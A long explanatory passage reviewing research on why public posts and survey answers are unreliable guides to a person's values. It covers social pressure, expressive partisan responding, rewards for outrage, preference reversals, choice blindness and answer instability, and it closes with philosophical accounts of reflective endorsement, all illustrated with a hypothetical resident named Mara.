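*Deliberative Discourse and Information Transmission Under Social Pressure* (2024) tested this kind of correction in two online discussion experiments. Some participants, the encoders, could share or withhold their opinions, while others, the decoders, tried to infer how private opinions were distributed among the encoders. Decoders were most accurate when social incentives were strongest, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They were fairly good at allowing for self-censorship and the wish to look good. They had more trouble when social incentives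 were weak and encoders kept quiet for other reasons, such as not wanting to repeat what someone else had said.

Braghieri showed a separate group of students the public answers and paid them for accurate forecasts of the private ones. They predicted the average shift fairly well but were poor at predicting who had shifted. Most did not recognize that the shift varied mainly with political ideology, and the most common guess, that white and male students would shift more, was wrong. They also treated agreement with some statements as much stronger evidence of a speaker's politics than it was. In the later version of the experiment, according to Orlando, students tended to take public statements at face value unless the researchers drew attention to social image.

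The two studies are reasonably consistent. People can correct their picture of a group when they know what pressure it is under, but the students did badly at judging individuals, and a value profile has to be right about one person.

To correct its reading of Mara, a model would need data on how common each view is among people like her when they answer privately. It would also need data on how often people with each view post it, keep quiet or claim the opposite, on this topic and in front of this audience. Suppose half her street privately opposes the shelter, 30% of opponents would write something like "Wrong place for it", and 10% of supporters would write it to fit in. Someone who writes it then has a 75% chance of privately opposing the shelter, because 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

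But that figure is for an average neighbour. If Mara hates conflict, and supporters who hate conflict have a 0.25 chance of writing such a post, the figure falls to about 55%, and we learn almost nothing from her post. Private surveys could provide the numbers for the street as a whole. To learn how much social pressure changes what Mara says, a model would need some of her private opinions to compare with her public ones.

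## When a political post signals loyalty to a group

Suppose Mara supports a political party, and the town's mayor belongs to the other one. The approval of her party's other supporters may affect what she writes, as her neighbours' approval may. She has noticed that empty shops are filling up and that a friend found work within a week, though she doesn't credit the mayor with either. Asked in a survey how the local economy is doing, she answers that it is getting worse.

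Political scientists call this expressive responding, which means giving an answer that is more partisan than one's underlying perceptions. They have mostly studied it in surveys, but Mara might do the same thing when she posts "This town is dying" under a photo of a closed bakery.

### Lying or thinking selectively

One explanation is deliberate misreporting, also called partisan cheerleading. Mara knows the economy has improved but says the opposite, perhaps to show what people on her side think of the mayor, or just because she enjoys saying it.

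The other is congenial inference. Most people don't have an opinion about the local economy ready to report, so they form one on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Mara already believes the mayor is doing a bad job, so she thinks of the bakery but not her friend. Her answer is sincere, but it draws on only part of what she has seen.

Either way, her answer is a poor guide to what she has noticed. Whether she is misreporting or thinking selectively matters more for predicting what she will do. If she is misreporting, she might still invest in a friend's café, because she knows trade is good. If she is thinking selectively, she may judge the café with the same bias. Asking her privately for her real opinion would help only if she is misreporting. Otherwise she has no hidden opinion to reveal, and somebody would have to remind her of her friend's new job.

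### How much of the partisan gap is expressive

Matthew Graham, a political scientist at Temple University, reanalysed the raw data from 44 American studies in 25 articles and preprints. The data include about 250,000 answers from 71,000 people. Most of the studies randomly assigned some participants to a treatment meant to reduce expressive responding. Graham put every answer on a scale from the most Democratic option to the most Republican one and measured the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average answers.

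The gap was about 19% of the scale without a treatment and about 14% with one, a reduction of roughly a quarter. Some treatments may be too weak to remove all expressive responding, so the full effect could be larger.

Even the original gap between Democrats and Republicans is smaller than claims that they live in separate realities suggest. Across 242 questions, their average answers correlated at 0.81 without treatments and 0.86 with them.

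The results varied by technique. In this table, a point is 1% of the scale:

| Technique | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for correct answers | A bonus for giving the official unemployment rate | Gap falls by about 6 points, or a third |
| Asking the "unasked question" | Letting people say whether they agree with a statement before asking if it is a fact | Gap falls by about 2 points |
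| Requests and pledges | Asking people to answer honestly | Gap falls by about 2 points |
| List experiments | Asking only how many statements people agree with | No evidence of expressive responding |
| Implausible beliefs | Asking which of two photos shows more people | Strong evidence, from two studies of one case |
| External validation | Comparing people's accounts of how they vote with official records | Strong evidence, from one study |

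The last study took place in Florida after Republican politicians attacked voting by mail in 2020. A sizeable share of Republicans whose voting records showed they usually voted by mail said they usually voted in person.

Payment has the largest effect of the widely used techniques, but it is also the hardest to interpret. It might make Mara more honest, make her think harder, or lead her to look up the answer or guess what the researchers believe. The table also doesn't compare the techniques fairly, because different techniques were mostly used on different topics and only eight of the 44 studies used more than one.

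Both explanations predict more expressive responding among people with strong party identities, who have more to express, and among educated people, who are more likely to know which answer favours their party. Graham found no good evidence of either pattern. Treatments reduced the gap by 17% among people who only lean towards a party, 27% among weak partisans and 21% among strong ones. The reduction was slightly smaller for people with graduate degrees (4.4 points) than for those who had not gone beyond high school (5.8 points), but this difference could easily be due to chance. The clearest difference was by race, with a much smaller effect among Black respondents than among white ones.

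So a reader can't assume that only fervent partisans exaggerate. Because the predictions failed, it is also unclear how often each explanation is right. Graham recommends keeping an open mind about both.

*Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) reports an experiment in which more than 2,800 Americans predicted economic statistics that the government had not yet released, so they could not look up the answers. Republicans were 0.44 standard deviations more optimistic than Democrats without a reward and 0.38 more optimistic with a $2 bonus for a correct answer, but the change in the gap was not statistically significant. People who could earn the bonus spent longer on the questions but wrote down much the same reasons as those who could not. Most participants seem to have meant what they said about the economy, even though Democrats and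 Republicans had conveniently swapped views of it after Donald Trump returned to office.

### Two photos of a crowd

The clearest evidence that people deliberately misreport comes from a survey question with an obvious answer. After Trump's first inauguration in January 2017, his press secretary claimed that it drew the largest audience ever, although photographs showed a bigger crowd at Barack Obama's in 2009. Within days, Schaffner and Luks (2017), in *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, surveyed 1,388 American adults. They showed half of them an unlabeled photo of each crowd and asked which had more people.

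Among Trump voters, 15% picked the obviously smaller crowd as the larger one, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of nonvoters. In Graham's reanalysis, which groups people by party instead, the figures are about 15% for Republicans and 4% for Democrats. If the 3% among nonvoters is the rate of careless answers, about four-fifths of the Trump voters who answered wrongly had another reason, and support for Trump is by far the most likely one.

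The other half of the sample saw the same photos but had to say which inauguration each came from. 41% of Trump voters were wrong, along with 21% of nonvoters and 8% of Clinton voters. Many of these people had probably never seen the photos, so a Trump voter could sincerely guess that the bigger crowd was Trump's. Only the wrong answers to the first question clearly involve saying something the respondent could see was false.

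In *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, Ross and Levy (2023) repeated the study more than two years after the inauguration and found a weaker version of the same pattern.

Some implausible partisan claims appear to be sincere, so it would be a mistake to read them all as signals of loyalty. In *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie* (2022), Graham and Yair tested whether people who said that fraud had decided the 2020 election believed it. Two requests for honesty, a list experiment and two chances to express related opinions made no detectable difference to how many people said so. The study also let people bet on predictions that Trump's allies were making. In November 2020, about 80% of the Republicans who predicted that Trump would overturn the result appeared to be sincere. In July 2021, more than 90% of those who predicted that evidence of fraud would return him to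 office also appeared to be sincere.

People can sincerely endorse a claim without being certain of it. Only about half of the people who endorsed the claim of election fraud were confident in it, and the rest found it plausible. A post saying flatly that the election was stolen could come from either group.

### Changing beliefs, stable loyalties

Some researchers took expressive responding as good news for democracy, since partisans who privately know the truth can act on it when they vote. Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding*, doubt this, arguing that there is little convincing evidence of widespread insincerity on the most divisive questions. In one study they review, paying people for correct answers did not narrow large partisan gaps in beliefs about COVID-19.

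Their second argument, which is more important for anyone reading Mara's posts, is that partisans often use factual beliefs to justify an allegiance they already have, so one belief can replace another while the allegiance stays the same. Suppose new figures convince Mara that the local economy is growing. She may now say that the mayor had nothing to do with it. If she learns that he persuaded a large employer to move to the town, she may say that the jobs are badly paid, and still plan to vote against him.

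Several experiments fit this account. Bisgaard found that partisans often accepted unwelcome economic news but then changed their minds about whether the government was responsible. In a study by Khanna and Sood, people who correctly reported that some data contradicted their view then questioned the data's credibility. People also kept supporting their preferred candidate after other researchers convinced them that the candidate had made false statements.

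People's unpaid answers also correlate more strongly with how they vote than their paid answers do. Malka and Adelman conclude that the unpaid answers reveal more about the loyalties that guide political behaviour. Graham objects that a person who doesn't believe a claim shouldn't count as a believer just for acting like one.

A partisan post can be poor evidence of what its author believes and good evidence of whose side she is on. For example, when asked which crowd was bigger, 15% of Trump voters and 2% of Clinton voters picked the smaller one. In a group with equal numbers of each, someone who gave that answer would have an 88% chance of being a Trump voter, because 15/(15 + 2) = 0.88. But the answer is almost no evidence of which crowd looked bigger to them. A correct answer is also weak evidence of how someone voted. Since 85% of Trump voters answered correctly, someone who did so would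 still have a 46% chance of being one.

And a program that correctly infers Mara's party from such a post can still be wrong about her values.

### When the party changes its position

People usually prefer policies that fit both their party and their ideology, so it is hard to tell which one they are following. Experiments can separate the two by changing which party appears to support a policy.

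In a 2003 study, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen tested how party endorsements affected support for generous and strict welfare policies. Liberals supported even a harsh policy if they believed Democrats backed it, and conservatives supported even a lavish one if they believed Republicans did. Participants denied that their party had influenced them, though they thought it would influence other people. The party's endorsement also changed what people assumed about the policy's facts and moral meaning. This is a serious problem for inferring values, because someone can sincerely defend her party's policy in the same moral language she would have used to attack it if the other party had proposed it.

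Trump has taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issue, and Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope used this in an experiment published in 2019. They told some people that he supported the liberal position and others the conservative one. Many Republicans moved towards whichever position they were told he held. Self-described conservatives were among the most likely to follow him, even towards liberal policies.

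Party cues can also change beliefs about facts. In a study by Lauderdale that Malka and Adelman describe, some Americans learned that Obama favoured free trade agreements. Democrats and Republicans then disagreed more about how many manufacturing jobs such agreements had eliminated.

People also respond to what a policy does. John Bullock found in 2011 that when people knew a reasonable amount about a policy, that information affected their attitudes at least as much as party cues did. Following a party can be a sensible shortcut for someone who has no time to study a bill and trusts the party to share her values. Bullock and colleagues later warned that party cues may only remind people which answer supports their side, in which case some apparent changes of mind would be expressive responding too.

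Suppose Mara's party backs the housing development, and she stops posting about skylarks. She may care about nature as much as before but have decided that the party must have a good reason, or she may not want to embarrass its candidate. A program might conclude from the change that she now cares less about nature.

### Rewards for outrage

Survey respondents rarely get any reaction to their answers. People who post do, and the reactions may affect what they write next.

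Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. They trained a program to recognise moral outrage, which they define as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, together with blame or a wish to punish. Half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the Supreme Court. The other half, who were less political, had tweeted about a passenger being dragged off a plane.

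In both groups, people expressed more outrage after their earlier outrage attracted more likes and shares. The effect was small. If someone who usually got five likes and shares got ten for an outraged tweet, the model predicted 2% to 3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. The effect was larger for people with a shorter history on the platform, who presumably had more to learn about their audience.

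Users in more ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage, even after the researchers accounted for each user's own ideology, and likes affected them less. They may already have learned from their feeds that outrage was normal. But angrier people may also choose to follow more extreme accounts, and the Twitter data can't rule that out.

Two experiments with 240 people tested whether likes change what people post. Participants repeatedly chose one of two political tweets to post to a simulated network. Over time, they learned to choose whichever kind earned more likes, outraged or neutral. The researchers had given them an incentive to collect likes, so the experiments show that people can learn what an audience rewards, but not how much Mara cares about the reward.

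Moral language tends to spread. *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) combined 27 studies covering 4.8 million messages and found that each additional moral-emotional word made a message 12% more likely to be shared. A large replication by the same team found an increase of 15%, compared with 20% in the original 2017 study.

Later work on whether approval makes people more hostile has had mixed results, though it measured hate speech or toxicity instead of outrage. The most supportive study, *Social Approval and Network Homophily as Motivators of Online Toxicity* (2024) by Jiang, Luceri and colleagues, looked at about 3,000 anti-immigrant users of X, according to USC Viterbi, their engineering school. Users' posts were more toxic after they received more approval than usual, and less toxic after they received less.

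Yang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *How social responses to online hate messages affect hatefulness*, found nearly the opposite on Gab, a platform popular with extremists. Likes and supportive replies to hateful posts were followed by less toxicity in the short term, while dislikes were followed by more hateful posts over the next three months. Markowitz and Taylor (2025), in *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate*, analysed 110 million messages on Parler, another lightly moderated platform. After a hateful post received more upvotes, the author's next post was less likely to contain hate, but their posts in the following week were more likely to.

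Markowitz and Taylor suggest that people may write their next post before they have seen all the upvotes on the last one. The most popular hateful posts may also come at the height of a quarrel that soon cools down. The evidence doesn't support a simple rule that each like makes the next post angrier, and results from Gab and Parler may not apply to somebody like Mara.

If likes encourage her outrage even slightly, the number of angry posts she writes about the council will exaggerate how much she cares. Her first post, which she wrote before getting any likes, may be better evidence than her fiftieth.

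### From anonymous surveys to public posts

Most of the evidence on expressive responding comes from anonymous surveys about facts. Mara's posts have an audience and often concern values, so it isn't clear how well the survey results apply to them. Malka and Adelman report no convincing evidence that people misstate their political attitudes to support their party, but the main methods for detecting expressive responding were designed for questions with correct answers. One method pays people for answering correctly, which researchers can do with a question about the unemployment rate but not with one about how much green space matters to Mara.

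An audience could make the problem worse. Graham and Huber (2022), in *The Expressive Value of Answering Survey Questions*, found that expressive answers in surveys seem to come more from internal motives than from a wish to be heard. Posting publicly adds another motive, the approval of other people. But a friend from the other party can rebut a false post with a photograph, which may make some people more careful.

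A single post about national politics, like a single vote, is also unlikely to change anything, so its author loses little by being wrong. An experiment by Robbett and Matthews, which Malka and Adelman describe, suggests that the parties' answers differ more when each person's answer matters less. Participants could earn money for correct answers to political questions. The gap between the parties was about 5 percentage points when people were paid based on their own answer, and about 13 when they voted and were paid only if the majority was right.

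Malka and Adelman cite research in which people shared headlines that favoured their party even though they knew the headlines were inaccurate. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online but doesn’t always inspire people to sign* describes a study in which outrage led people to share petitions more. The extra sharing predicted more signatures, but apart from that effect, outrage was associated with fewer, so sharing an angry petition is evidently not the same as being willing to sign it.

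The most direct test asked people about tweets they had written. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility*, compared how much outrage the writers reported with how much other people saw in the same tweets. Observers saw more than the writers reported, especially observers who spent more time learning about politics on social media. In follow-up experiments, overestimating individuals' outrage also led people to think that whole groups were more hostile and more extreme. The writers may have played down their anger afterwards, but if observers do overestimate outrage, a program trained to treat their readings as correct could learn to overestimate the anger Mara felt when she wrote her posts.

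## How question format and time change what people say they prefer

People can contradict themselves even when they have no audience to please and no party to support. The form of a question sometimes changes which of two options they rank higher, an effect psychologists call a preference reversal. People also answer the same question differently at different times.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

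The classic example uses a pair of bets like this one from Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*:

- The safer bet has a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1.
- The long shot has an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50.

A bet's expected value is its average result over many plays. The safer bet's expected value is (35 × 4 − 1 × 1)/36, or $3.86, and the long shot's is (11 × 16 − 25 × 1.5)/36, or $3.85. People may reasonably prefer either bet, but they should put the higher price on the one they prefer. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot.

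The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this pattern in 1971. The economists Grether and Plott set out to discredit the finding as applied to economics. They expected it to shrink or disappear with stronger incentives and stricter controls, but it persisted.

Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, tested 184 people with less evenly matched bets: an 80% chance of £12 and a 25% chance of £50. Participants chose between the two bets eight times. They also valued each bet four times, by moving a slider to the amount of money they considered equally good. Their answers could affect what they were paid. In all, 117 people usually chose the safer bet but valued the riskier bet more highly, and only one person did the opposite. Eighty-five people chose the safer bet all eight times, yet valued the riskier bet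 at more than £12, the most the safer bet could pay.

Mara could face a similar choice between giving her $500 to a legal challenge with a slim chance of saving the whole meadow and giving it to a tree-planting project that will almost certainly do a little good. She might pick the trees if her assistant asks which she prefers, but name a larger sum for the legal challenge if it asks how much each deserves.

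### Why the two answers differ

One explanation is that some people's preferences are circular. Someone might prefer the long shot to £7, £7 to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the long shot. Her choice and her prices would then both accurately reflect her preferences.

Another explanation is noise: people are unsure what a bet is worth to them, and they have more room to overvalue the long shot. £20 isn't obviously too much for a bet that could pay £50, but it is for one that pays at most £12.

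According to a third explanation, people construct a preference when someone asks for it, and the form of the answer affects what they pay attention to. Naming a sum of money draws attention to the prizes, so people may start from £50 and not come down far enough. Choosing between the bets draws attention to the chance of winning anything.

To separate these explanations, Loomes and Pogrebna also estimated what each bet was worth to people from their choices alone. They repeatedly asked people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum, which ranged from £4 to £11. Someone who takes the bet about half the time when the alternative is £7 values it at roughly £7.

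| | Safer bet | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Average value inferred from choices | £8.18 | £6.55 |
| Average value people named | £8.87 | £18.32 |

Only 13 of the 184 people showed a reversal when their values were inferred from choices, so circular preferences explain little of the effect. Noise plays some part, since people's four answers varied much more for the long shot than for the safer bet. But people who named a high value for one long shot also tended to name a high value for another (a rank correlation of 0.92). The values they named for a long shot correlated only weakly (0.17) with the values inferred from their choices about the same bet. People were consistent within each format, which noise alone wouldn't produce, but the two formats gave quite different results. This fits the idea that people construct their answers differently for each task. Collins and James (2015) also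 explain reversals as a combination of format effects and noise.

Loomes and Pogrebna don't treat either format as revealing people's true preferences. Whether or not people would call the mismatch a mistake, it can have practical consequences. A government that asks people how much they would pay for environmental projects could end up funding ones they wouldn't choose.

Constructed preferences aren't completely arbitrary, though. According to one theory, how good a sum of money seems depends on how it ranks among sums a person has seen recently. *A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model* (Forsgren, Frimanson and Juslin, 2025) tested this by showing some participants mostly small sums and others mostly large ones, then giving everyone the same choices. It found strong evidence, among the 728 people analysed, that the earlier sums made no difference. But people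 did value the same gambles differently when the researchers presented them as paid jobs.

### A reversal in moral judgment

Similar reversals occur in moral judgments. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, asked people to judge programmes for treating an invented cancer. In each of nine pairs, one programme saved more patients and the other spared patients a symptom such as chest pain or depression. The abstract reports 500 participants across three studies, but the final samples total 413.

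Some participants chose which programme was more ethical to fund, or rated both. Others did a matching task, filling in a missing survival rate to make the two programmes equally ethical. Suppose programme A saves 88% of patients but leaves them in pain, and programme B saves 80% without pain. If someone who can't see A's figure says A would need to save 84% to match B, she must prefer A, because it actually saves 88%.

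| Share of judgments favouring the more effective programme | Choice or rating | Matching |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: different people did each task | 60% | 85% |
| Study 2: the same people did both, about two weeks apart | 44% | 59% |

In the second study, the question format changed which programme most judgments favoured. Asking for a number seems to make people give more weight to whatever the options express in numbers, just as asking for a price makes them give more weight to the prize.

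Many of the changes in that study were probably noise. Averaged over the nine pairs, about 29% of judgments reversed in the expected direction and about 17% in the opposite direction. If random changes are equally likely in both directions, the format accounts for only the difference, about 12 percentage points.

The third study kept the rating task the same but showed the programmes either side by side or one at a time. People rated the more effective programme as more ethical when they saw the two together, but rated them about equally when they saw them separately. A survival rate is hard to judge without a comparison, while pain is easy to understand by itself. About half the recruits failed a comprehension check, but including them didn't materially change the results.

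### Defending an answer one never gave

People may also fail to notice when someone swaps their answer for a different one. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and several experiments have tested it with moral and political opinions.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some were printed on a paper slip that covered reversed versions. When participants folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and came off, leaving their ratings next to the reversed statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been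 reversed.

Participants noticed just under half of the reversals, even counting those they reported only afterwards. Sixty-nine percent missed at least one, and three independent raters judged that 53% had argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals. Participants were more likely to notice a reversal if their original rating was extreme, but they still missed 31% of reversals when that rating was at the very end of the scale.

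A similar team ran a bolder version before Sweden's 2010 election, reported in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013). The 113 voters filled in a survey on issues that divided the two main coalitions, while the experimenter secretly filled in a second copy favouring the other side and stuck it over their answers. Voters corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% accepted an overall score that contradicted their original position. Their voting intentions then moved by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 2 points in a control group.

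The study reports that 48% of these voters were open to switching coalitions, but that figure includes people who were undecided from the start. Only 10% switched from one side to the other, and another 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided.

Later studies also found that people miss many altered answers, but the rates vary widely:

- Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, found that participants corrected about half of the altered answers. Their attitudes were still shifted a week later.
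- Björklund and Pärnamets report a correction rate of 58% among 118 people.
- American voters corrected 12% of altered answers in one experiment and 41% in another, according to *Depolarizing American voters* (2020).
- In Argentina, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in voting intentions. People were also less confident in altered answers, even ones they hadn't noticed.

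Some participants may notice a swap but say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports evidence of this from people's behaviour and pupil size, and the lower confidence in Argentina is consistent with it. But staying silent out of politeness doesn't easily explain why attitudes were still different a week later. Participants may have persuaded themselves while explaining the altered answers.

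A fluent argument in one of Mara's posts doesn't prove she believed it before she started writing. This may matter most for posts drafted by AI, since Röttger and colleagues found that people rarely edit such drafts.

### Answers that change over time

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse argued that people's answers on major issues were unstable because many people had no real opinions on them. He called these answers "nonattitudes". In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued instead that people hold several conflicting considerations and answer according to whichever ones come to mind. Mara might oppose new housing after a walk in the meadow and support it after a phone call about her daughter's rent.

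Other researchers replied that people have stable opinions but single questions measure them badly. If so, averaging many questions on the same subject should cancel much of the error. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder found in 2008 that such averages were much more stable than single answers. If answers to one question correlate at *r* between two occasions, the average of *k* similar questions should correlate at:

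*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If each question has a correlation of 0.4, the average of ten questions would have a correlation of 4/4.6, or 0.87. This assumes that the questions all measure the same opinion and that their errors are unrelated, which may not be true if the questions share a format.

The dispute lasted partly because the data were poor. *Measuring Issue Preferences* (1989) points out that earlier analyses relied on surveys that questioned people only three times, which wasn't enough to test the explanations properly.

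Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-option question twice in one survey, separated by other questions. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer, though nothing relevant had happened in between. If everyone had answered at random, the figure would have been 50%. In a 1948 study that asked people about their vote twice, a month apart, the figure was somewhere between 11% and 33%.

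Neither better question wording nor putting the same question before both versions reliably reduced the inconsistency. The second change should have helped if people were answering from whatever the previous question had brought to mind. Jenke and King conclude in a related talk, *Is Survey Instability Due to Respondents Who Don't Understand Politics*, that people have stable preferences but make errors when reporting them, partly because their minds wander.

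The 23% figure gives a rough idea of how much to trust one answer. Suppose everyone has a usual answer and gives the other one with probability *e*, independently each time. Two answers from the same person will then differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). For this to equal 0.23, *e* must be about 0.13, so about one answer in eight would differ from the person's usual one. Taking the majority of three separate answers would reduce the error rate to about 5%. Real people probably differ in how consistent they are, and a post takes more effort than a survey answer, so these figures are only a guide.

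Basic values seem fairly stable. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) followed New Zealand adults for three years and found that people largely kept their positions relative to one another on Schwartz's values. Values look steadier than single opinions, but part of the difference may come from measurement. A value score usually averages several questions, so it would be more stable than the answer to one question about housing even if the underlying value and opinion changed equally fast.

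### A post as an answer to a question

A post is also like an answer to an open-ended question, and people often take their subject from the day's news. Mara wrote about the meadow in the week the council voted on it. If the local paper had led with rising rents, she might have written about her daughter instead, and a program would have inferred a different priority from the same person.

In most posts, people also judge one thing at a time. Mara can praise the meadow without comparing it to beds in a homeless shelter or saying how much she would pay to save it. Lemli and Landy's third study suggests that judging things separately favours whatever is easy to judge by itself, such as a child hearing a skylark, over benefits that only become clear in a comparison. To divide $500, Mara has to compare the options and put a number on each, so her answer could differ from her posts even if every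 post was sincere.

Mara's opposition to the development is probably more stable than her views on the donation. Lemli and Landy note that people are more consistent in judgments they have made many times. She has argued about the development for months but may never have compared the charities.

More posts can help, but only if they weren't all responses to the same events. Fifty posts from one planning dispute can show that Mara consistently opposes the plan, but not whether she would care as much about nature in another setting. It would be much better evidence that she values nature if she also brought up wildlife in posts about holidays, school trips and supermarket packaging over several years.

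Old posts are probably better evidence of values than of current opinions. Suppose Mara opposed new flats by the station ten years ago, when her daughter was at primary school. The post may reflect a lasting attachment to the town's character, but it is weak evidence of whether she would oppose the flats now that her daughter is struggling to pay rent. If a newer post supports the flats, she may have changed her mind or been responding to a different question. A program would need several posts from each period, preferably about different events, to tell which is more likely.

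## What a person would endorse after reflection

Mara could hold an opinion for ten years and drop it after an afternoon reading the planning documents. Her posts would then be good evidence of what she believed, but not of what she would endorse on reflection. Philosophers have tried to specify what kind of reflection should count, and experimenters have studied what people do when given a chance to reconsider.

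### Informed desires and ideal advisers

In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test of desires that he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible, with nobody praising or blaming her. Brandt counted a desire as rational only if it would survive this process. Suppose Mara dislikes the developer because a different builder once cheated her father. If her dislike would fade once she had properly taken in how little the two firms have in common, it fails Brandt's test.

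But what a fully informed person wants for herself may be useless to someone who knows less. If Mara already knew everything about the plan, she would not want to read it, though the real Mara probably should. In 1986, Peter Railton therefore asked what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk could make him worse. A Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

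Michael Smith, writing in the 1990s, added that the ideal version's desires must fit together coherently. He stressed that the ideal version is an adviser rather than a model to copy. Smith used Gary Watson's example of a squash player who has just lost badly and feels like hitting his opponent with the racket. A perfectly rational version of the player would walk over and shake hands, but he would advise the real one to keep away until he had calmed down. Similarly, an ideally calm Mara might write the council a courteous letter, but advise the Mara who is furious at one in the morning to close her laptop.

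Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account relies on the desires people have about their own desires, which he called second-order desires, rather than on an ideal version of the person. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to act on his desire to stop. Mara may want to read another angry thread and wish that she didn't want to. She can report this herself, so it is much easier to find out than what she would think if she knew everything.

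Watson objected that a second-order desire is only one more desire. If Mara wants to be less angry because her sister teases her about it, that wish may represent her no better than the anger does, and appealing to a third-order desire would raise the same question. Frankfurt later replied that the regress stops when a person commits wholeheartedly and has no interest in reconsidering. Such a commitment may settle which desire is hers, but she can still be wholehearted about a plan she has misunderstood.

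### When reflection can end in different places

All the accounts that use an informed adviser assume that reflection would end in one place. Connie Rosati challenged this in 1995, arguing that to judge different lives properly, an adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside, and that some experiences change how a person takes in the next. Someone who has been homeless for years may no longer be able to experience a meadow as Mara does. Rosati also asked why the actual person should defer to an adviser who had become a near stranger through all this experience.

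David Velleman had made a related objection to Brandt. The same fact can reach a person as a statistic, a photograph or a story, and each may move her differently, but the requirement that she be "vividly informed" doesn't specify which to use.

The view a person reaches after even modest reflection can depend on the order in which they read things. Suppose Mara is undecided about a new development, so her position is 0, and positive numbers mean support. An article about rents would move her by +2 and one about wildlife by −2, but she gives half weight to anything that contradicts the view she has formed so far. If she reads about rents first, she ends at 2 − 1 = +1 and supports the development. If she reads the same articles in the opposite order, she ends at −2 + 1 = −1 and opposes it.

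Smith answers that this is a defect in Mara's reasoning, and that fully rational people would converge. Nobody can check whether they would, since nobody is fully rational, but long disagreements among careful people are some reason to doubt it.

Another reply is to count only what a person would endorse regardless of the order in which they considered things, so long as that order was reasonable. If Mara would back the land trust whichever article she read first, she endorses it. If her answer depends on the order, she endorses neither charity. This seems plausible, but somebody still has to decide which orders are reasonable, and on hard questions few answers may pass this test.

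Rosati suggested in 1996 that reflection should happen under conditions whose results the actual person would care about. Mara may trust what she thinks after a night's sleep and a talk with her sister, but not what she would think after six years of studying housing economics. This makes the target less ambitious and much easier to use. It also helps that the order of reflection matters less for some errors than for others. If Mara has misread the plan and half the land will stay open as a park, reading the documents in almost any order will correct her. But the order is likely to affect her conclusion about how to weigh the other half against her daughter's rent.

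### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

In 2022, the economists Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck tested whether people regard their own inconsistencies as mistakes. In *Reconsidering mistakes* (2026), Bayle, Dubois and Varaine describe the experiment, reanalyse its data and repeat part of it.

The 110 people in the laboratory first saw 18 rules for choosing between lotteries and said which ones they wanted their own choices to follow. Six were standard rules of rational choice, six were control rules built as their opposites, and six were distractors. A rule that someone selected could later replace their own choice and determine what they were paid. People selected the standard rules 85% of the time and the control rules 10% of the time.

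Participants then chose between real lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the rules they had selected. Finally, the experimenters showed them each conflict between a rule and a choice. They could change the choice, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

| Response to a conflict | Standard rules (468 conflicts) | Control rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the choice to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
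| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Did not resolve the conflict | 41% | 44% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck focused on cases where people resolved a conflict between a rule and a choice. In those cases, people kept the rule and changed the choice 79% of the time for standard rules, compared with 36% for control rules. This is decent evidence that people saw many of their violations as errors. But people left about two-fifths of the conflicts unresolved, even after seeing the inconsistency.

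Selecting a rule also didn't make people follow it. People broke the standard rules in 30% of the relevant choices when they had selected those rules and in 24% when they hadn't, but the difference was not significant in the reanalysis. So if Mara posts that she always puts people before property, her post may not help much in predicting how she would divide $500.

The original analysis pooled the six rules. When Bayle and colleagues analyzed each rule separately and accounted for each person having made many choices, people were reliably more willing to correct violations of the standard rule than of its opposite for only two of the six. One was transitivity, which says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The other was the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that adding a third option shouldn't reverse the ranking of the first two. For example,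 if Mara prefers the land trust to the food bank, hearing about a donkey sanctuary shouldn't make her prefer the food bank.

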